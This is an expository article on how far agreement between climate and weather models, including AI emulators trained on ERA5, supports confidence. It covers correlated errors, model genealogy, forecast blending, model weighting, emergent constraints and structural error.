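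How strongly a mismatch with a physics-based model counts against an AI model depends on the quantity. A mismatch on water vapour, the energy balance or the contrast between land and sea is strong evidence against the AI model, because theory and observations support the physics-based result. Physics-based models differ widely on how much sunlight clouds reflect. An AI model that matches the physics-based model AM4 on clouds has therefore reproduced only one of these differing results, and a mismatch is a reason to investigate both models.

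A model's failures in a simulated world can also be informative, even if the simulation is wrong about the Earth. Ai2 trained one version of ACE2 only on SHiELD's simulation of recent decades, much as other models train only on the observed past. It then ran this emulator with carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level while the seas warmed as observed. In SHiELD, which provides the right answer for its own world, the land and air still warmed considerably. The emulator produced far too little warming because it had learned to associate part of the sea's effect with carbon dioxide. If a method can't determine from SHiELD's past how SHiELD's climate responds, there is little reason to trust it to do so for the Earth, whose record is no longer and has gaps.

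Ai2 largely repaired the fault by adding simulations in which sea temperatures and carbon dioxide varied independently. The new version, ACE2S-SHiELD+, separated their effects better in combinations it had not seen, and needed about 25 percent fewer training samples than either of its predecessors. But only a physics-based model can supply such training data, since nobody can vary the Earth's carbon dioxide at random. An AI model repaired this way learns the physics-based model's response to carbon dioxide, including any errors in that response.

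## What does agreement between models show?

When observations can't settle a question, scientists often check whether different models give the same answer. In 2007 the IPCC expressed confidence in its projections partly because all models predicted substantial warming from rising greenhouse gases. That year, Richard Seager and colleagues reported that 18 of 19 climate models projected a drier American Southwest.

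The biologist Richard Levins explained in 1966 why agreement between models can support a result. Because every model simplifies, a result may come from the simplifications and not from the system. If several models simplify in different ways and still reach the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one model's errors. Philosophers call such a result robust. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The argument fails if the models aren't independent. If two microscopes of the same design show the same speck, the speck may still come from a flaw in the design.

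### The dispute over robustness

Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, made a rough survey of articles published since 1990 in six leading climate journals. They found 118 that relied on agreement between models as a source of confidence. They found no discussion of how independent the models had to be for their agreement to justify that confidence, and only one limited attempt to measure independence, which researchers mostly assumed.

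Choosing the best models can make the problem worse. One study selected six models that simulated the South Asian monsoon well, and another selected six that reproduced Arctic sea ice. Both treated agreement among their six models as a reason for confidence, but only one model was in both groups. Pirtle and colleagues point out that the models in each group may suit the task because they share some feature, which could also be why they agree.

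Wendy Parker, who proposed judging models by their adequacy for a purpose, examined several ways to get from "the models agree" to "the projection is probably true". One is to show that at least one model in the set is adequate for the question, because if all the models agree, the adequate one does too. But modelling groups build what they can, and nobody knows how much of the range of plausible models they have covered. Another is the jury theorem, under which a large majority is almost certainly right if each voter is right more often than not and votes independently. Climate models don't meet the independence condition. Parker concludes in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that none of these arguments justifies a significant increase in confidence for present-day climate models.

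The best-known defence comes from Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*. She accepts that many climate models are variants of one another, so their agreement can't match the evidence for Avogadro's number, which Jean Perrin supported with thirteen methods whose errors had different sources. But all greenhouse gas models contain equations for how the gases absorb and emit radiation, which she calls their causal core, while they represent clouds, ocean mixing and other processes differently. Observations and experiments separately support the core and many of the other assumptions, and 14 such models reproduced twentieth-century warming in 58 simulations. In Lloyd's view, this combination supports the causal core and, through it, the results on which the models agree.

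The two positions are compatible, because Parker considers what agreement shows by itself, while Lloyd considers it together with much other evidence. Lloyd's argument is strong for greenhouse warming, since physicists have tested the radiation equations independently of any climate model. It is weaker for projections of rainfall in the American Southwest, which depend more on less well-supported parts of the models.

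Lloyd's argument lends little support to most AI models. A physicist can test a radiation formula in a laboratory, but nobody can take one layer out of a neural network and check it against nature. The AIMIP models don't take carbon dioxide as an input, so they can't contain the causal core Lloyd describes. NeuralGCM is a partial exception because it has a physics core.

### Family trees of climate models

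Climate models have common ancestors. In the 1960s, four groups tried to build a realistic global model. Many later groups began with a copy of another group's code, and former students and junior researchers from the early groups started others. Writing a complete model from scratch costs so much that hardly anyone does it. According to Pirtle and colleagues, the 23 models in the IPCC's 2007 report included several successive versions of the same model and two pairs of models that differed mainly in resolution.

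Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, showed that much of this ancestry can be recovered from the models' output alone. They used control simulations, in which the forcing stays constant, and measured how similar the models' variations in temperature or rainfall were across space and time. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar models first, then joins the resulting groups until every model is on a single tree. Although the method uses no information about who wrote the code, it grouped models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmosphere component, and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that most models in the next generation were also closely tied to their predecessors.

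Kuma and colleagues later traced the history of the models' code. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that they sorted 167 models into 12 main families by their atmospheric physics. Models in the same family tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties. A simple count of how many models agree on a projection therefore gives more weight to families with many members.

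However, similar output does not prove common ancestry, since any two accurate models resemble the Earth and therefore each other. One has to compare the models' errors to find out how much a second model adds.

### The effective number of models

Suppose that $n$ models each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average of zero, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error $\bar{e}$ contains $n$ terms for the individual models and $n(n-1)$ terms for pairs:

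$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

For $m$ fully independent models, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of models,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Eight models with an error correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth $8/5.2$, or about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging them reduces the typical error by 19 percent, whereas averaging eight independent models would reduce it by 65 percent.

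Adding more models hardly helps. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

As $n$ grows, $(1-\rho)/n$ shrinks towards zero, so the effective number approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 2 models | 8 models | 30 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
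| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Two models with a correlation of 0.2 are worth as much as an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.6.

The same calculation shows how models can agree closely and still be wrong. Each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a part of its own, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The differences between models depend only on the second part. If eight models have a typical error of 1 degree and a correlation of 0.6, their results scatter by about 0.6 degrees around their average, but the average is typically off by 0.8 degrees. With a correlation close to 1, the models would agree almost perfectly, however large their error.

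Real sets of models are less uniform, because some pairs are more closely related than others. Climate scientists sometimes give related models less weight for this reason. The formula measures only the benefit of averaging, so an effective number of 1.5 does not measure how likely the models are to be right.

### Many networks, one training set

AI models can be related through their designs, training data and training objectives. In WP-MIP, the ten physics-based models solve their equations in various ways and on several kinds of grid, but five of the six AI models are graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points on a mesh. Three of those five follow GraphCast's design. Five of the six AI models trained on ERA5, four of them trained further on ECMWF's analyses, and all six trained to minimize squared error. The AIMIP models vary more in design, but the project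 required all of them to train on ERA5.

Networks with different architectures can learn the same errors from shared training data. If ERA5 is half a degree too warm over a desert, a graph network and a diffusion model trained on it will both learn the extra half degree, and the better they learn, the more closely they will agree. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a trained model as tied to the characteristics of its reanalysis. Scoring the models against ERA5 would not reveal the error, because ERA5 is too warm there as well.

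AI models trained on ERA5 also learn the behaviour of the physics-based model that helped to produce it. ECMWF makes ERA5 by fitting a run of that model to twelve hours of observations at a time, and the states at midnight and 6 a.m. Greenwich time come from the same run. To predict the 6 a.m. state from the midnight one, as *WeatherBench 2* (2023) points out, an AI model only has to learn to imitate that model. A family tree of weather models should therefore place most AI models on ECMWF's branch, even though they contain none of its code.

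Differences between models can expose faults in a reanalysis, but models that share a training set may not show those differences. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, describe a case from seasonal forecasting. Some El Niño predictions differed from the rest of a multi-model ensemble, and researchers traced the difference to a previously unknown fault in the underlying reanalysis. If every model had relied on that reanalysis in the same way, there might have been no difference to investigate.

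AIMIP shows that agreement between models on the past can mean little. The eight models largely agreed on the average climate of recent decades, but they had been trained to reproduce ERA5's weather in most of those years. Pirtle and colleagues argue that agreement counts only if the models could have disagreed, and this training made disagreement unlikely. The models' results differed greatly for much warmer seas, for which ERA5 has no examples.

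Agreement outside the training data is more informative, but it can also mislead. In the warmer-sea runs, ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 all predicted cooler land, despite their very different designs. This cooling contradicts well-understood physics, although under Levins's argument the models' agreement should count in its favour.

### How correlated are the errors?

The most direct measurement comes from Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*. They ran ten AI weather models from the same ERA5 states on 30 dates across all four seasons and scored the forecasts against ERA5. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, the average correlation between two models' error maps was 0.51 after one day, 0.60 after seven and 0.57 after fifteen.

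Garg and colleagues also calculated what fraction of the average squared error remained after they averaged all ten forecasts. The inverse of this fraction is the effective number of models. The fraction was about 0.50 on day one and peaked at 0.62 around day eight, so the ten models were equivalent to between 1.6 and 2 independent ones. (The correlation of 0.51 would give 1.8 for day one, slightly less than 2, probably because the models' errors aren't all the same size.) High correlations also occur outside weather forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models.

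It would be wrong to blame all of this correlation on ERA5, because even flawless models would have correlated errors. Suppose two models each simulate one possible course of the weather, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the real weather $Y$ is a third draw from the same distribution, with variance $s^2$. The errors are $X_1 - Y$ and $X_2 - Y$. Each has variance $2s^2$, and they have $Y$ in common, so

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{\sqrt{2s^2}\,\sqrt{2s^2}} = \frac{s^2}{2s^2} = 0.5$$

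If both models instead predict the conditional mean, their errors are identical and the correlation is 1. Most of the ten models were trained on squared error, which pushes them toward the conditional mean. Correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 are therefore possible without any fault in the training data. Garg and colleagues attribute most of the shared error to the limits of predictability. Their results show that averaging these ten models brings little benefit, but they do not establish the reason.

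The amount of error was also related to network type at small scales. For features larger than about 2,000 kilometres, all the models had similar amounts of error. Below about 800 kilometres, the amounts were more similar among models with the same type of network than among models with different types. The graph networks were the most alike, but two of the three came from ECMWF, so some of their similarity may come from shared developers and training methods. The comparison covers only the amount of error at each scale, so models with similar amounts may still have errors in different places.

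Garg and colleagues left out physics-based models. Including them would have helped to separate the effect of training data from the limits of predictability. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based model and found a correlation of 0.54 between their daily error scores over Europe. Both models failed badly on the same February day. But these scores measure the size of each day's error, not its direction. Two models could make large errors on the same days but in opposite directions, in which case averaging their forecasts would help a lot.

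Even closely related models can fail on different days. An experimental hybrid nudges ECMWF's physics-based model towards a version of AIFS, its machine-learning model. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) reports that the hybrid and the operational AIFS had similar numbers of severe failures in six-day forecasts between June 2024 and February 2026, but not always on the same dates.

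No published study appears to have measured how the errors of AI and physics-based global models correlate when direction counts as well as size. The public WP-MIP archive would make it possible. By July 2026 it held 42 sets of forecasts and analyses from five centres, all on one grid. An analyst could:

1. Take the forecasts that start from ECMWF's analysis.
2. Remove features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres, which the AI models smooth out.
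3. Subtract the same analysis from every forecast to get the errors.
4. Correlate the errors of each pair of models, separately for each lead time.
5. Repeat the calculation with the other centres' analyses, since any error in the reference enters every model's error and raises all the correlations.

If training data are an important source of shared error, the models trained on ERA5 should be more alike than the physics-based models are. The German AI model, which was trained on a different reanalysis, should resemble the ERA5-trained models less. This can be tested once its forecasts from ECMWF's analysis are available, but a test with this one model wouldn't be conclusive, because it also differs from the ERA5-trained models in its time step and training method.

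The AIMIP archive would allow a similar test for climate. An analyst could average each model's five runs, subtract an observed climate and correlate the resulting error maps between models. The observed climate could not come from ERA5, because subtracting ERA5 would remove the errors that the models learned from it. For rainfall, the satellite and gauge data that Pallotta and colleagues used would be suitable. CMIP6 contains atmosphere-only runs of many physics-based models for comparison.

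### Mixing AI and physics-based forecasts

Forecasters already benefit from combining AI and physics-based models, as initial tests of the American HGEFS showed. An earlier study, *An ensemble of data-driven weather prediction models for operational sub-seasonal forecasting* (2024), combined forecasts from several AI models with a physics-based ensemble. The combined forecast was at least as good as either the AI forecasts or the physics-based ensemble alone, even where the AI forecasts were weaker.

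It may seem odd that adding a worse forecast can help. Suppose the better model has a typical error of $\sigma_1$ and the worse one $\sigma_2$, and that the worse one gets a weight of $w$. The variance of the combined error is

$$(1-w)^2\sigma_1^2 + w^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

For a very small $w$, this is less than $\sigma_1^2$ whenever $\rho < \sigma_1/\sigma_2$. If the worse model's error is 20 percent larger, adding that model can improve the forecast as long as the correlation is below 0.83. Giving it a weight of 20 percent lowers the typical error by about 4 percent if the correlation is 0.6, but raises it by about 2 percent if the correlation is 0.9. Less correlated errors cancel more often, because one model is more likely to be too warm when the other is too cold.

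Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of such a blend in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*. They combined MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's physics-based ensemble for Britain, with the ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS. They gave 80 percent of the weight to whichever system was more accurate at each lead time. From November 2024 to January 2025, the blend predicted temperatures at British weather stations better than either system alone at every lead time from one to five days. They found similar results for wind speed, and for temperature in July 2025.

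To find out whether the AI was responsible, Sop Nkuiate and colleagues replaced AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The new blend was about as good. When they instead combined ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles with each other, the result was worse at almost all lead times. They explained the difference by splitting the CRPS of a blend into two parts. For two systems with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$,

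$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{blend}} = w_1\,\text{CRPS}_1 + w_2\,\text{CRPS}_2 - w_1 w_2 \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[F_1(z) - F_2(z)\right]^2 dz$$

where $F_1(z)$ and $F_2(z)$ are the two systems' probabilities that the temperature will be $z$ or lower. The first two terms are the weighted average of the separate scores. The last term measures diversity, or how much the forecasts differ. It can only improve the score, though a blend beats its better member only if the diversity outweighs the cost of including the worse one.

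| Two-day temperature forecast | Diversity, as a share of the blend's score |
|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK and ECMWF's AI ensemble | About 12% |
| MOGREPS-UK and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | About 11% |
| ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles | About 9% |

The order fits how the models are related, since AIFS learned from data that ECMWF's physics-based model helped to produce, while the Met Office developed its model separately. But the differences in diversity are small. As Sop Nkuiate and colleagues acknowledge, the accuracy of the individual systems matters more, and MOGREPS-UK was the most accurate on all but the fifth day, which gave the blends that included it an advantage. The researchers also used scores from the test period to decide which system got the larger weight, which slightly favours the blends.

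A blend of all three systems did best, especially from the second day onwards. Even blending ECMWF's two related ensembles improved forecasts up to 15 days ahead. A forecasting centre that already uses ECMWF's physics-based model might gain more from adding a less closely related AI model, such as the German one, if it is accurate enough. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues did not test such a blend.

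## How should disagreement between models be turned into a stated uncertainty?

Forecasters can reweight the models in a blend as each day's observations come in, but climate scientists can't do this for a projection of 2080, so they have to decide how much uncertainty the disagreement between models implies. The simplest method is to treat the share of models that project an outcome as its probability. If 18 of 19 models project a drier American Southwest, the chance of drying would be 95 percent. But the same method applied to AIMIP would give a chance of more than one in three that land cools when the sea warms, which is almost physically impossible.

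Counting models would work if they were a random sample of all the models that fit current knowledge. CMIP is an "ensemble of opportunity", made up of the models that groups were able and willing to run. Katzenberger and colleagues count more than 84 models, many of them closely related, from at least 43 institutes. This selection can make the spread too narrow. Groups often don't submit their most extreme runs, and the IPCC's 2001 report discarded two models because they projected extreme warming. The spread can also be too wide, because a model with a serious known fault counts as much as any other. Nobody can tell from the spread alone whether it is too narrow or too wide.

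### Splitting the uncertainty

It still helps to know where the disagreement comes from. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked this out for temperature with 15 models and three emissions scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to each simulation and treated the curve as the response to forcing and the wiggles around it as internal variability. The total variance at a given time and place is then

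$$T = M + I + S$$

where $M$ is the variance between the models' curves, $I$ is the variance of the wiggles, and $S$ is the variance between the scenarios after averaging over the models.

Suppose one model projects 1.5 degrees of warming under low emissions and 3.5 under high emissions, while another projects 2.5 and 4.5. Within each scenario the models are 1 degree apart, so $M$ is 0.25. The scenario averages are 2 and 4 degrees, so $S$ is 1. If internal variability has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, $I$ is 0.01, and the choice of scenario accounts for 79 percent of the total. In a small region, where internal variability might be 0.5 degrees, that share falls to 67 percent.

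Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability made up 40 to 60 percent of the uncertainty about the next decade in most regions. Four decades ahead, differences between models were the largest source of uncertainty almost everywhere. By the ninth decade, differences between scenarios mattered most over much of the globe, but differences between models still mattered most at high latitudes. For rainfall, *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2011) found that internal variability dominated everywhere in the first decade and remained the largest source of uncertainty in many regions until the third.

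The shares also depend on how the modellers set up the comparison. Lehner, Deser and colleagues repeated the calculation for two later generations of models in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020). The table shows the shares for local temperature, averaged over the globe. The share for internal variability is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total.

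| Source | Models | 2015–2024 | 2045–2054 | 2085–2094 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | CMIP5 | 55% | 9% | 2% |
| | CMIP6 | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| Differences between models | CMIP5 | 14% | 26% | 24% |
| | CMIP6 | 40% | 65% | 45% |
| Scenario | CMIP5 | 31% | 65% | 74% |
| | CMIP6 | 2% | 26% | 54% |

Scenarios account for a smaller share of the uncertainty in CMIP6 projections than in CMIP5, partly because the CMIP6 models disagree more and partly because the CMIP6 scenarios begin nine years later, in 2015. Neither reason concerns how uncertain future emissions are.

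A fitted curve can also include slow natural swings in the estimated response to forcing. To measure this error, Lehner and colleagues took many runs of a single model and treated each as if it came from a different model, so the true value of $M$ was zero. For temperature over the British Isles, the method still attributed as much as 50 percent of the uncertainty to differences between models, depending on which model they used. They avoided the problem by using seven models that had each been run between 16 and 100 times, because averaging many runs isolates the response without a fitted curve. For winter rainfall and snow near Seattle, internal variability still causes over 70 percent of the uncertainty at the end of the century, so better models would narrow that projection very little.

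$T$ is not the full uncertainty. $S$ depends on which scenarios people chose to write, and those scenarios have no assigned probabilities. $M$ leaves out any error that all the models share.

### Three kinds of ensemble

Modellers build different ensembles to study these sources separately. They can restart one model from slightly different states, alter its settings, or compare many models. AI developers have rough counterparts to all three methods.

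| Ensemble | AI counterpart | What its spread shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, restarted | One network with varied noise or starting states | Internal variability, as that model simulates it | Errors in the model's settings and structure |
| One model, altered settings | One network design, retrained to get different weights | How far the result depends on those settings or weights | Errors built into the design or the training data |
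| Many models | Networks of different designs | Some structural uncertainty, mixed with everything else that differs | Errors the models share, and designs nobody has built |

A restarted ensemble needs enough runs, and Katzenberger and colleagues suggest at least five. They describe a study in which groups of two or three simulations showed warming after a volcanic eruption, although eruptions are known to cool the planet. AIMIP asked for five runs per model. That is enough for a fair estimate of the average, but an estimate of the spread is typically off by about 35 percent with five runs, compared with about 10 percent with 50. The model's own variability may also be wrong. Lehner and colleagues found that the share of near-term uncertainty in global temperature due to internal variability differed by almost 50 percentage points depending on which model was used to estimate it.

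Changing a model's settings can reveal a great deal of uncertainty that restarting it can't. In 2005 David Stainforth and colleagues published more than 2,000 runs of a Met Office model, made on volunteers' home computers, in which they varied settings such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. Depending on the settings, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the simulated planet by less than 2 to more than 11 degrees. That range was far wider than the range across the world's other climate models at the time, although many of the settings that produced the most warming were probably unrealistic.

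Retraining a network is a weaker version of this experiment. A physicist can give a plausible range for the speed of falling ice, but a network's weights have no physical meaning, so nobody can choose a plausible range for them. Developers instead start training from different random weights. The resulting networks fit the training data about equally well and may differ elsewhere, so disagreement between them is a useful warning that a case lies outside the data. Agreement is less reassuring, because the networks can share an error. Sun and colleagues trained several FourCastNet networks from different random weights on data without strong cyclones, and the storms in all of the networks' forecasts stopped deepening at about the same pressure. Varying the training years or the error measure would come closer to changing a physics-based model's settings.

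Some systems combine the first two kinds. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, for example, pools forecasts from four separately trained networks and adds different random noise to each run. All four networks have the same design and learned from the same data, so the spread of their forecasts doesn't capture errors they share as a result.

### Weighting the models

If some models are better than others, and some are near-copies, treating them all alike wastes information. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, give model $i$ the weight

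$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}$$

The numerator gives more weight to models that simulate the recent past well. $D_i$ is the distance between model $i$'s simulation of that period and observations, so the numerator is 1 for a perfect model and near zero for a poor one. The denominator reduces the weight of models that closely resemble others. $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$, and each similar model adds at most 1 to the denominator. The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ set how small these distances must be to count as close.

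Suppose two identical models project 5 degrees of warming and an unrelated one projects 3. The plain average is 4.3. If all three perform equally well, the numerators are the same and only the denominators matter. Each of the identical models has one exact copy, so its denominator is $1+1=2$. The unrelated model has no relatives, so its denominator is 1. The weights are therefore in the ratio ½ : ½ : 1, and the weighted mean is

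$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 5+\tfrac12\cdot 5+1\cdot 3}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1} = 4.0$$

The pair now counts as one model. If the pair also matched observations less well, with $D = \sigma_D$ compared with $D = \sigma_D/2$ for the third model, the mean would drop to 3.6.

The result depends on the constants, and a very small $\sigma_D$ gives nearly all the weight to one or two models. To guard against this, Brunner and colleagues treated each model in turn as the real Earth. They chose the strongest weighting for which the future simulated by that model fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted projections in at least 80 percent of these tests.

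They applied the method to 33 CMIP6 models. Under high emissions, the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 fell from 4.1 to 3.7 degrees, and the 66 percent uncertainty range narrowed by 13 percent. The best model got about four times its equal share of the weight, and the three worst got less than a twentieth of theirs.

A further test treated each of 27 older CMIP5 models in turn as the real Earth. The weights typically improved the probability score by 12 to 22 percent, but made it worse in about 15 percent of cases. This is good evidence that a model's past behaviour contains some information about its future. However, the test replaces the Earth with another climate model, so it can't detect a fault that both generations of models share.

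For AI climate models the formula would be much less useful, since a small distance from ERA5 mainly shows that the training worked.

### The models that warmed too fast

CMIP6 forced the IPCC to stop treating all models equally. The new models simulated rainfall, sea ice and the Southern Ocean better than the CMIP5 models did, according to RealClimate (2021), a blog written by climate scientists. But their estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, varied much more. Sensitivity was above 5 degrees in 18 percent of the new models, and 27 percent were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model.

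Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest article by climate scientists, describes the evidence that most of the high-sensitivity models were wrong. As a group they reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. A large review in 2020, led by Steven Sherwood, combined the historical record, evidence from ancient climates and studies of individual processes such as cloud changes. It estimated a 66 percent probability that the sensitivity is between 2.6 and 4.1 degrees.

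For its 2021 report the IPCC built its projections of global temperature in four steps:

1. It assessed climate sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, and arrived at a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees.
2. It averaged the results of three published methods for adjusting the CMIP6 projections to fit observed warming.
3. It ran a simple model of the planet's energy balance with the sensitivity and ocean heat uptake it had assessed.
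4. It averaged the results of steps 2 and 3, as the IPCC explains in the caption to its summary figure.

The assessed projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 degrees lower than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario. The stated uncertainty was therefore a judgement about several kinds of evidence, including the models, and no longer the spread of the models.

This method produces only a global average, but someone studying crops needs local heat and rainfall. The Carbon Brief article therefore recommends a simpler screen based on the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. Keeping only models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2 degrees reproduces the IPCC's global figures but discards 40 percent of the models. Some of those may be the best available for other questions, such as future drought in the American Southwest,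 which is very uncertain for reasons that have hardly anything to do with a model's sensitivity. The article also suggests keeping the hot models for studying unlikely but dangerous outcomes.

The blog post *How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts the screen as a stopgap but warns that a permanent one would encourage developers to tune their models to a single number. A model can match recent warming because its errors cancel, and they may no longer cancel in a different climate. The post suggests requiring models to meet minimum standards on several measures instead.

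A more damaging criticism is that a high-sensitivity model could have warmed too fast because it got the pattern of sea-surface temperature change wrong, even if its sensitivity was right. *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* (Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the models' excess warming to their failure to reproduce the cooling of the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean between 1981 and 2014. That cooling slowed the observed global warming because temperature changes in these regions have an unusually large effect on the planet's energy balance, mainly through clouds.

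To test this, Armour and colleagues gave the atmospheres of eight models the observed sea temperatures. The sensitivity implied by the models' behaviour over the observed period dropped to an average of 2.1 degrees, in line with observations. Even the models with a high long-term sensitivity gave low values. The team estimated that all eight would have warmed at about the observed rate if they had simulated the observed pattern of sea temperatures. If so, recent warming is poor evidence against a high sensitivity.

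This doesn't show that the hot models are right. The 2020 review did not use the recent warming rate as a constraint, and Armour and colleagues still consider its very likely range, roughly 2 to 5 degrees, well supported. But it weakens the upper limit on the transient response, which the proposed screen uses, because the IPCC relied more on recent warming to set that limit.

### Emergent constraints

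The link between recent warming and climate sensitivity is an example of an emergent constraint. Researchers look for something observable today, $x$, that correlates across models with something they want to know about the future, $y$. They fit a line

$$y = a + b\,x$$

to the models and then insert the observed value of $x$. For instance, models that warmed faster between 1981 and 2014 tend to have a higher sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.68. Armour and colleagues inserted the observed rate of 0.18 degrees per decade into this relationship and got a sensitivity of 2.7 degrees, with a range of 1.5 to 3.9, before they corrected for the pattern of warming.

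A constraint is appealing because it uses the disagreement between models. A model that is wrong about both $x$ and $y$ still helps determine the line. But the constraint works only if the Earth lies on the same line as the models, and nobody can observe whether it does.

Researchers can partly test a constraint by recalculating it with a new generation of models. In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues took eleven published constraints on climate sensitivity, most of them derived from CMIP5, and recalculated them with CMIP6. Nearly all the relationships weakened, many of them substantially. The resulting ranges were 51 percent wider on average, and the best estimates were 12 percent higher. Schlund and colleagues thought this was most likely because developers had changed how their models represent clouds. A constraint that works because one cloud process causes most of the differences between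 models can fail when another process becomes the main cause.

Some constraints were probably coincidences from the start. If 25 models were independent, about 11 of every 1,000 unrelated quantities would correlate with sensitivity at 0.5 or more, positively or negatively, by chance. If shared code makes the 25 models equivalent to only ten independent ones, the number rises to about 140. A researcher who searches the archive for predictors will therefore always find some.

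A known physical mechanism is the best protection against being misled by a relationship between models. In 2006 Alex Hall and Xin Qu showed that models that lose more reflective snow per degree of warming during the spring thaw also lose more per degree under climate change. The same process drives both, and the relationship held up in CMIP5. But even a sound mechanism and a successful retest don't guarantee that a constraint is reliable. The constraint based on recent warming has a clear physical basis and gave similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6, but both generations had the same error in the pattern of ocean warming.

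### Can structural error defeat a probability forecast?

Weighting and emergent constraints both assume that imperfect models can supply roughly correct probabilities. The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2014 with an imaginary pond of fish. Let $x_t$ be the population in week $t$ as a share of the most the pond can hold. A modeller believes that

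$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$$

while the fish really follow

$$x_{t+1} = 3.6\,x_t(1-x_t) + 0.32\,x_t(1-2x_t^2+x_t^3)$$

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step, so the model would pass any ordinary test. Suppose the modeller knows the starting population is between 0.2999 and 0.3001 and runs an ensemble over that range. After eight weeks, the model's runs all lie between about 0.42 and 0.48, while the true rule gives a population between about 0.32 and 0.37. The ensemble accounts correctly for the uncertain starting state, but its narrow forecast range excludes the true population. More runs would not help, because every run uses the wrong rule.

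Smith and others call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth applied the argument to the official British climate projections of 2009, which gave probabilities for 25-kilometre squares to the end of the century. The Met Office had allowed for structural error in the projections, estimating it by comparing its model with those of other centres. The three critics objected that such a comparison can't capture errors common to all the models, and concluded that the detailed probabilities were not a sound basis for decisions.

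William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg replied in 2016 that the fish example shows only that a small structural error can ruin a forecast, not that this happens in climate models or how quickly. Climate projections also concern averages over decades, not the state of the atmosphere on one day. The fish example illustrates this difference, since the average population over thousands of weeks is within 1 percent of 0.5 under either rule.

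That reply is persuasive only for some quantities. If the 4 in the modeller's rule were really 3.83, the fish population would settle into a repeating cycle of three values. The long-run average would still be 0.54, but the model's probabilities for individual values would be badly wrong. For global average temperature, the record of old projections is evidence that structural errors haven't ruined the result so far. No comparable record supports a probability for the wettest day of the 2080s in one 25-kilometre square, and the objection seems right for that quantity.

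### Ranges, probabilities and storylines

Despite these problems, scientists still have to advise planners. Suppose a city is considering a flood wall that costs 10 million and would prevent 100 million in damage if a certain flood occurred. Going by average cost alone, the city should build if the chance of the flood is above 10 percent. It can apply this rule directly only if it has a probability. But if one defensible weighting of the models gives 6 percent and another gives 15 percent, whether the city builds depends on the choice of weighting, and publishing a single figure would hide this.

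Giving a range is a weaker claim than giving a probability. "The models project 5 to 30 percent more rain" describes only the models, and the range is best read as the least uncertainty a planner should assume. Readers easily take it for the full uncertainty. The IPCC's 2013 report allowed for this by taking the range that covered 90 percent of the models' projections and calling it only "likely", which in its vocabulary means a chance of at least 66 percent. The lower confidence reflected an expert judgement about what the models might all have missed. Smith has argued for also publishing, next to any probability from models, an estimate of the chance that the models are seriously misleading.

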